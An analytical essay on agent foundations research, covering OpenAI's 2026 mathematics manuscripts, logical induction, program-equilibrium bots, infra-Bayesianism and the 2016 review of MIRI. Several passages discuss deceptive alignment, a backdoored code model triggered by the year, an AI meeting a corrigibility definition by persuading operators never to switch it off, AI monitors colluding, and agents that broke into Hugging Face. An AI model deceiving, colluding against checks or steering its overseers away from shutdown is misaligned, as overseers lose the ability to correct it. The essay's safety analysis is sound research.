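When Nesov wrote in April 2025, he could only assume that AI would one day be able to do this kind of research, but there is now much better evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

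One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that keeps getting thinner. The model's claimed proof would rule them out in a whole strip, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI*. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had already said that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year (Mediafax, *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*).

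The manuscripts vary in quality, and nobody has checked them all. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one ruined its argument and undermined the other two. None of the three had a Lean proof, Mowshowitz notes. OpenAI revised another 14. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

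OpenAI also told the magazine that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advised people to treat this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures. Even allowing for many errors, the release makes it hard to argue that AI cannot do original mathematics at a high level.

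### Proving a theorem and choosing a definition

Most of these problems had already been stated, unlike the central problems of agent foundations. OpenAI told the model in its prompt that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". That instruction would not be useful for the problem of embedded agency, because nobody has written down what would count as a solution.

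Suppose a theorist defines a corrigible agent as one that never resists when its operators try to switch it off. An AI system then finds an algorithm that meets the definition and proves it in Lean. The proof is correct, but the algorithm might meet the definition by persuading its operators never to switch it off. Lean would not detect this, because the fault is in the definition. Mathematicians face a milder version of the problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that they must still judge whether a formally checked result matters and whether its assumptions are sensible. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant.

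The model may also be able to find questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked, Infobae reported. If the mathematicians are right, this is an important step, although finding a new question in a field with settled definitions is easier than finding the definitions.

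AI agents have done worse at research where people have to judge the result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. These are only two cases, and they come from machine learning rather than agent foundations. Still, we would expect this contrast with the mathematics if AI systems are currently much better at reaching a fixed target than at judging whether their results are worthwhile.

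Some of agent foundations does consist of problems that have already been stated. Wyeth and Hutter left open whether their repaired version of AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it, and a theorist could put a question of that kind to an AI system today. Cifuentes extended the theorem on world models by removing two of its assumptions, which is another task that AI could plausibly do. Faster proofs could also help indirectly with definitions, because a theorist might learn within a day, instead of after a year, that a proposed definition has absurd consequences.

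Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter on Nesov's post, recommended that people who plan for a hand-off put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier. The essay *You should delay engineering heavy research* illustrates the reasoning with space travel. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive later than one launched in 2040, because the later probe would be much faster. In 2025 this reasoning favoured theory, which needs hardly any engineering, but by October 2026 it also applied to proofs. A theorist who spends two years on a difficult proof may be overtaken by a model that needs a few hours. The theorist would probably help the hand-off more by making vague questions precise and explaining why they matter.

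### Who would direct the AI systems

Good questions are useful only if someone puts them to a capable AI. Jurkovic thought that AI agents would continue a line of research only if the leaders of AI companies wanted it or let the agents decide. Researchers should therefore build their credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, because otherwise the work would probably be wasted. He also expected a period in which AI agents could carry out research well but not manage it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would be more likely to hire people with recognised credentials. Agent foundations starts with little credibility, since Dewey found that few AI researchers supported HRAD.

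Wentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong people in mind. He argued that no company was far ahead of the others, and that if even one sold access to a model near the frontier, researchers could use it for their own agendas without asking permission. They should therefore learn to use AI systems well. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies have far more computing power than outsiders and would keep much more of it for themselves once AI could automate research, so outsiders would fall behind. He thought safety research mattered only if it kept pace with work on making AI more capable. Wentworth doubted that computing power was what limited alignment research.

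Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models once these became dangerous enough, for example in cyberwarfare, or might sell them only to large, wealthy customers. If progress sped up, a 90-day lead over a rival might mean a gap in capability as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI had not released its mathematical model when the manuscripts came out and gave no release date, so outsiders could not choose which problems it worked on. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI also spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Teixeira and Ruthenis expected this kind of gap.

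But other companies were not far behind. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)). Money was not always an obstacle either. When OpenAI announced ten other results in August, it said finding them had cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices it charged for an existing model, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also mentions a programme that offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. Wentworth looks right about most proofs a theorist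 might want, but Teixeira may be right about the hardest.

### Whether anyone could trust the result

The hand-off also requires AI systems that do the work honestly. Kajus, a commenter sympathetic to Nesov's argument, called this a big "if". Another commenter, Haiku, rejected the argument altogether. Haiku argued that the AI would be misaligned and would become harder to correct as it grew more powerful, and that the same technology would speed up work on more capable AI at least as much as safety research. Kabir Kumar objected that Nesov was assuming a powerful AI with little agency. Someone replied that the AI systems of the day were like that, which was a fair answer in April 2025 but is much less convincing after the Hugging Face incident.

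Handing this research to AI is in tension with the original case for it, because Soares wanted researchers to work on problems that nobody could safely hand over to a machine. People would have to rely on an AI system to produce the theory meant to let them judge whether they could rely on it. Nesov could reply that people will use AI for alignment research whatever theorists do, and that telling it what to work on is safer than letting it choose.

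Machine-checked proofs remove part of the problem, because people don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof that Lean has accepted. One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that the most important things to prepare for a hand-off are a way to verify the work and evidence about whether the approach can succeed. They also thought people should be more reluctant to hand over work that is hard to explain or judge. In agent foundations, the work that fits this description is mostly choosing definitions. A dishonest AI could offer a definition with a flaw that serves its own aims, along with many correct theorems about that definition.

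In the fictional example, the hand-off is worth no more than empirical research if there is only a one-in-four chance that somebody gets capable and honest AI systems to do the work. That chance probably depends on timelines too. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, people will have little time to use AI of roughly human ability, under their control, before superintelligence arrives. If automation comes later, Forethought expects slower progress afterwards and perhaps a long period in which people can employ such systems as researchers. A hand-off would work best in that period, when theorists could review the AI systems' work and ask for another attempt. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, theorists may get the theorems but have no time to find out whether the definitions were right.

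## What the research has produced

Agent foundations researchers have produced enough definitions and theorems that outsiders can judge part of the work by its results. Most of these results answer a question from the 2014 agenda, often in a simplified setting.

### Logical induction

The most complete result concerns logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to facts that would take too long to work out. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues offered what they called a partial solution, which treats probabilities as prices in a stock market.

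In this market, every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the share costs 75 cents, the market gives the statement a probability of 75%. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements each day. Each trader is a computer program that uses the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. The programs must be efficient, which in computer science means that their daily running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or the cube.

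Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof doesn't appear until day 100. A trader that buys one share a day will have spent $50 by then on shares worth $100. If the price still doesn't change, the trader gains another 50 cents every day forever, and it never risked more than $50. In the terms of the theory, this trader exploits the market. The formal definition uses a set of numbers:

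$$\Big\{\,W\big(T_1+\cdots+T_n\big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \ W \text{ fits the proofs found by day } n\,\Big\}$$

T₁ to Tₙ are the trader's purchases and sales. W is one way of labelling every statement true or false, and W(…) is the trader's net gain or loss if those labels are right. The trader exploits the market if the values of W(…) never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

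*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, explains how many other properties follow from this one condition. If an efficient program can find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can make money from it, so a logical inductor's prices must come to reflect the pattern. For example, if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so the price must eventually settle down. Traders can profit even without knowing what is true. If a statement and its negation together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of receiving $1.

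The digits of π are a useful example because they seem to have no pattern that an efficient program could use. Garrabrant and colleagues considered a list of claims that certain digits are 7s, with each digit so much further out than the last that nobody could compute the nth digit on the list by day n. If the market kept pricing these claims at 8 cents, 100 shares would cost $8 and pay about $10, because about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader could buy one share at a time whenever the price was below 9 cents, waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 12 cents, a trader could profit by selling. So a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Each price moves to $1 or zero once there has been time to compute the digit.

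This result assumes that no efficient method can pick out places where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, which nobody has proved. It also holds only in the long run, and doesn't guarantee a sensible probability for any particular digit on any particular day.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. On day n it does the following:

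1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b).
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2 to the power −n dollars that day, however the statements turn out.

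The combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader would too, since it contains a fixed fraction of that trader. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Suitable prices always exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it must do neither at some price in between. The same rule handles self-reference, as in the statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the statement is true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. A logical inductor settles on a price so close to 50 cents that traders can't tell which side it is on.

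Logical induction also helps with the problem of trusting a successor. In the long run, if a logical inductor assumes that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%. It can still make exceptions for paradoxical statements like the one about its own price. This form of self-trust avoids the contradictions that arise in formal logic, but the theorem covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm. A machine deciding whether to build a different machine also has to judge what the new machine would do.

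The algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying one list after another and checking each against every combination of true and false for the statements that the combined trader might trade. With 50 statements there are about a quadrillion combinations, and every extra statement doubles the number. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal". They also couldn't give a computable limit on how long the prices take to become accurate. The algorithm doesn't choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought.

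"Logical Induction" (2016) compares its method with Solomonoff's method of prediction. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising complexity is common in machine learning. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will lead to practical methods in a similar way. Ten years later, no widely used method seems to have come from it.

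### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Theorists have also solved a special case of the decision problem, in which two programs play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But a single extra space in one program's code would make both betray.

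*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't, so its choice depends on what the opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

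It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Let A mean that one FairBot cooperates and B that the other does, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". The programs' code guarantees that

$$\Box B \rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box A \rightarrow B.$$

Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half separately. Therefore

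$$\Box(A \wedge B) \;\rightarrow\; (A \wedge B).$$

If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both will cooperate, and the proof system can establish this implication from their code. By Löb's theorem, the theorem behind the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, the system can then prove that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, so both cooperate.

The two FairBots can have quite different code, which partly answers the agenda's question about what counts as a copy. But the original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in 2016, while he was at MIRI. With Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, he later studied a program called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which looks only at proofs up to k characters long. Two DupocBots cooperate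 if k is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof, which would never fit within the limit.

In a common version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player facing DupocBot can't get the 5 points, because DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. So when both players use DupocBot, neither has a reason to switch to another program.

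Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked the theory of these limited programs in Lean. They also worked out how DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will betray. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this question open.

Duclaux and colleagues had a different motive from the researchers who invented FairBot. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another, and they want to prevent the two from cooperating against them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that have only partial information about their opponent, such as which family of models it belongs to. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other, which suggests that developers should control how much AI agents can find out about one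 another. They cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face, some of which ended their own runs to get information for the others. The theory shows one way such cooperation could arise, but there is no sign that those agents proved theorems about each other.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also tested language models on games of this kind in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they removed comments and names that might give away the answer, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one.

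Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, an openly available model, write programs to play against each other. The agents could revise their programs nine times after seeing the opponent's submission. The researchers told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive when it helped, and others simply to score as many points as possible. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon stopped analysing code and wrote simple variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

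The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about FairBot. Tit for tat works without access to the opponent's code but needs several rounds, whereas FairBot can cooperate in a game played only once. The agents also used no formal proofs. AI has since become so much better at mathematics that a version with proofs might now be feasible, but it would still test short programs written by language models. The models themselves are very large neural networks, and nobody knows how to prove that such a network will cooperate.

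### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been working since 2020 on agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the world. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis H can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the action a with the best expected reward in the worst case that H allows:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{p\,\in\, H}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\text{reward} \mid a\big]$$

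A hypothetical delivery robot can take a valley road or a hill road. It earns 10 points on the valley road if the road is dry and nothing if it floods, while it always earns 6 on the hill road. The chance of a flood is 10% according to one forecast and 60% according to another.

| | Expected points if the risk is 10% | Expected points if the risk is 60% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 9 | 4 | 4 |
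| Hill road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A Bayesian robot that gave the 10% forecast a probability of 80% would expect 8 points from the valley road and take it. An infra-Bayesian robot would take the hill road, which guarantees 6 points even if both forecasts are wrong. The worst-case figures hold for any flood risk between 10% and 60%, even if it changes every day in a way that no forecast describes. But if the real risk were 35%, the valley road would earn an average of 6.5 points a day, so the infra-Bayesian robot would lose half a point a day by avoiding it.

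People sometimes reason from the worst case too. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) discusses bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People often prefer to bet on an urn that they know is half red than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability of drawing red can explain this, because both colours would need to have a chance below 50%. Worst-case reasoning can explain it. If the chance of red in the unknown urn is somewhere between 30% and 70%, a bet that pays $100 is worth $30 in the worst case on either colour, compared with $50 for the known urn.

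An infra-Bayesian agent starts with several hypotheses and learns from experience which ones are true. Theorists try to limit its regret, which is the reward it loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers hypotheses that specify a recommended action for each situation and the minimum result of taking it, but nothing about other actions. Such a hypothesis can be true even in a world too complicated for the agent to model, which makes the approach promising for embedded agents.

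Kosoy and Appel also found a way to handle opponents that copy or predict the agent. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and considers both that the copy might cooperate and that it might betray. Kosoy and Appel add an artificial rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it acts differently from its copy. The two can't act differently, and the infinite reward keeps that outcome from counting as the worst case. The worst case is then 3 points for cooperating and 1 for betraying, so the agent cooperates. The method works only if the agent already knows that its opponent is a copy.

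By 2026 researchers had applied the theory to machine learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than standard ones in the worst case. The comparison favours infra-Bayesian agents, since they plan for the worst case and standard agents don't. Developers would also want to know how much reward infra-Bayesian agents lose in ordinary conditions, and whether the method can work for systems as large as a language model.

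### Cartesian frames

In 2020 Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames to describe agents that have no fixed boundary with their environment. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each way the rest of the world might be, and the resulting world in each cell. Theorists can draw different tables for the same world, treating either a person or that person's whole team as the agent. They can also define words such as "control" and "observe" exactly. An agent controls whether a door is open if one row leaves it open in every column and another leaves it closed in every column. It observes whether the door is open if, for any two rows, it can follow one if the door is open and the other if it is closed. No agent can both control and observe the same fact, because it could then make the door closed if it is open and open if it is closed, which is impossible.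 Cartesian frames gave theorists a more precise language but no algorithm for building an agent. Garrabrant soon moved on to finite factored sets, a related theory of time and causation.

### Ideas that passed into empirical research

The ideas that have most influenced empirical research are concepts rather than theorems. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what would happen if training produced a neural network that itself searched for ways to reach a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser and warned that its goal might differ from the one its developers intended. They used the term deceptive alignment for the possibility that it would behave well during training so that the developers would not change its goal.

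Experimenters have since produced simple versions of these failures. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end. In 2024 Hubinger and others at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Neither experiment establishes that a network had learned to search for plans, and the Anthropic researchers had created the hidden behaviour on purpose. But both groups were studying problems the 2019 paper had described.

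The other influential idea is an analysis of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four versions in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

| Variant | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores partly reflect error | The top student in an exam was probably also lucky |
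| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal only in ordinary conditions | A sweet taste is a good guide to ripe fruit but a bad guide in a sweet shop |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Holding a thermometer in a warm hand does not heat the room |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims manipulates the measure | A company hides debts from lenders who rely on its accounts |

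Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used these categories in 2022 to interpret an experiment on language models. They optimised a model's answers to score well with one automated judge, and used a second judge to stand in for what people really wanted. As they optimised harder, the first judge's scores kept rising, but the second judge's scores rose and then fell.

Defenders of agent foundations cite ideas such as the early work on deception and Goodhart's law as evidence that theory helps empirical research. Critics reply that this work was conceptual and contained little mathematics, so it gives no reason to fund more mathematics. Some defenders don't mind whether the work is called conceptual or mathematical, because the same researchers were doing both.

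The critics are right that neither idea depended on the formal results. Hubinger and colleagues did not need logical induction or Löb's theorem. Charles Goodhart, an economist, stated his law in 1975, and statisticians had understood the regressional version for much longer. But both ideas are connected to the research programme. Garrabrant worked on both papers as well as on logical induction, and the danger of a search that finds a program with its own aims was already one of the problems of embedded agency. The ideas might well have appeared without the theorems, but they might not have appeared as early without people whose job was to think about agents in general.

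Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a better example of mathematics from MIRI that applies directly to Goodhart's law. A quantilizer starts from the actions a person might take and keeps, say, the highest-scoring 10%. It then picks one of these at random, with more weight on those the person is more likely to take, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. A disastrous plan that a person would almost never choose remains very unlikely. Developers get a similar guarantee when they have a language model write ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, though they didn't need Taylor's theorem to think of this method.

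### The agenda's problems in 2026

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly what problem an AI system should solve and why a practical system could be expected to solve it. They thought theorists could start by defining the problem, but could explain why practical systems worked only once those systems existed. By this standard, a theoretical problem can be solved even if the solution is too slow to run.

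None of the agenda's problems is completely solved, though logical uncertainty comes close. Theorists have made the most progress on what an agent should believe and how it should act in simple games. They have made much less progress on how to give an agent good goals or keep it open to correction, the problems that matter most directly for alignment.

| Problem | What a solution would provide | Main results | State in 2026 |
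|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Sensible probabilities for statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved | Logical induction | Largely solved in theory, with no practical method |
| Trust in a smarter successor | A way to approve a successor without predicting everything it will do | Logical inductors' trust in their own later beliefs | Partly solved, for beliefs only |
| Decision theory | A way to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently | FairBot, DupocBot and the infra-Bayesian treatment of copies | Partly solved, for special cases |
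| Learning from inside the world | A definition of the worlds that contain the agent, and a rule for weighing them | Infra-Bayesian learning without an exact hypothesis | Open, with progress on incomplete hypotheses |
| Finding the goal in a model of the world | A way to locate something like diamond in a model that doesn't mention it | Wentworth's work on natural abstractions | Open |
| Openness to correction | An agent with no incentive to deceive its designers or resist changes | Informal accounts such as Christiano's | Open |
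| Specifying good goals | A reliable way for a system to learn what to value | Training on human feedback, without a formal guarantee | Open |

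## How reviewers and critics judged the progress

Outsiders had much less information to judge by in 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff found the research hard to assess because few people knew the subject well enough, so they organised a review of MIRI's recent work and published the conclusions when they announced the grant.

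### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about software that reasons about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI would gain by hiring more people. This also helped exclude older papers that Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have worked on.

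Christiano was one of four technical advisers, with Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two advisers read each of the four papers and judged how much it would help with the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student to assess how new and difficult the work was. The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside reviewer because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so MIRI presented it to Dewey and Christiano. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

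The reviewers concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. With one exception, they found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was less sure of its judgement about the research's relevance than about its progress. Some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

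Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. The size of the grant is a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy thought of the research, because its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the results. It was unsure of its own assessment, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, hoped that MIRI would draw more people into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time.

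### What the reviewers found in the papers

The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about HOL, a formal logic that some proof-checking software uses. It addressed how a program can trust its successor if it may install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided the obstacle from Gödel's work by making stronger assumptions for longer chains of successors, which allows a chain of any length chosen in advance.

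In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called the result an important milestone. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on a program that updates itself. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive work they knew from MIRI, yet rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb, and so thought the problem would probably never arise.

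*Inductive Coherence* described a way to give mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them. For example, the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than 100%. An outside reviewer objected that someone who needed an answer soon couldn't tell how close the current probability was to the final one. Logical induction, the stronger theory that followed, has the same weakness.

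An adviser added that a system could miss some patterns and still be safe, as long as it was appropriately uncertain. But a system could meet the paper's standard while being certain of something it hadn't proved, if it would correct itself given more computing time. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, in which researchers found that the method systematically overestimated the value of its options, corrected the error, and improved practical systems.

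The third paper concerned learning to predict the results of computations when some of those results take a very long time to arrive. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and couldn't confirm the main result, but suspected someone could repair it. They thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. Another reviewer thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. Neither thought much of the paper. Their estimates differ so widely that one reviewer's opinion about difficulty is weak evidence.

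### MIRI's forecasts and replies

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. MIRI thought reviewers were unlikely to find the papers impressive without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares (2016) published his detailed forecasts and his replies to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

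| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" verdict from outside reviewers | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | Technically impressive, and an important milestone |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | Little new, with gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed |

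Soares's four probabilities add up to 63%, so he expected fewer than one good verdict on average, and MIRI got one. He predicted the general tone well but not which paper would do best. He had written that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. After the reviews, he admitted that the proof in the third paper was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

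Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was compelling by itself, but MIRI cared about how they were related. One method respected logical relations, while the other picked up patterns, such as 5s and 3s being equally common among the digits of π. The simple ways of doing each were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to do both led to logical induction. One adviser had noted that this conflict might be more interesting than the paper under review. MIRI can fairly claim that two papers most reviewers found dull contributed to its best result, though this is only one case.

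The replies also contain an email in which Yudkowsky explained what he counted as progress, using the example of an off switch for AI. At first, people joke that whoever holds the switch might be in danger. Later they realise that nobody knows how to make an AI system indifferent to being switched off. Then someone solves the problem for an ideal agent, and much later someone finds a solution that works in practice. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for this indifference completely failed, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because it turned a joke into a problem that people could work on. He also thought difficult mathematics often meant that researchers were still confused, in which case asking professors how hard the proofs were was a poor way to measure progress.

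### What could count against the research

MIRI's forecast raises an awkward problem, because a bad review is no evidence against research that would get bad reviews anyway. Let G mean that MIRI has made good progress and U that a reviewer is unimpressed. Bayes' rule gives the odds of good progress after the review:

$$\frac{P(G\mid U)}{P(\neg G\mid U)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}\times\frac{P(U\mid G)}{P(U\mid \neg G)}$$

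If reviewers are equally likely to be unimpressed by good and poor progress, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed by good progress and a 95% chance of being unimpressed by poor progress. A funder who starts out 50% confident that progress is good should then drop only to about 46% after a bad review, but rise to 80% after a good one.

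MIRI said that unfamiliar work takes a long time to explain. This may have been right, but a critic pointed out in an online exchange with Soares after the review that a group doing poor research could say the same. Dewey had worked with MIRI and studied its agenda at length but was still unconvinced, and the critic thought the best explanation was that MIRI wasn't doing much good research. Soares blamed himself for part of the misunderstanding, because he had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which failure each topic would prevent instead of explaining that MIRI mostly didn't choose topics that way.

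Soares hoped that MIRI's choice of problems would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving them or failing to. By 2026 the record was mixed. Theorists had largely solved logical uncertainty in principle, but not the problems of giving an agent good goals or keeping it open to correction. The lack of solutions to those two problems is hard to interpret because few people have worked on them.

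He also thought he was more optimistic than the advisers that basic research could change what kind of powerful AI people build first. Since then, developers have built the most capable systems by training neural networks, and there is no sign that agent foundations has moved them towards anything else. This is better evidence against the programme than the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm, because it concerns something the research was supposed to achieve.

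### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. By then it wanted a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. MIRI used the dispute to explain its approach to donors in *MIRI update and fundraising case*. With four days left in that year's fundraiser, MIRI had received about $384,000, which Soares estimated was perhaps 35–60% of what he would have expected based on past fundraisers. He didn't know whether the review had caused the shortfall.

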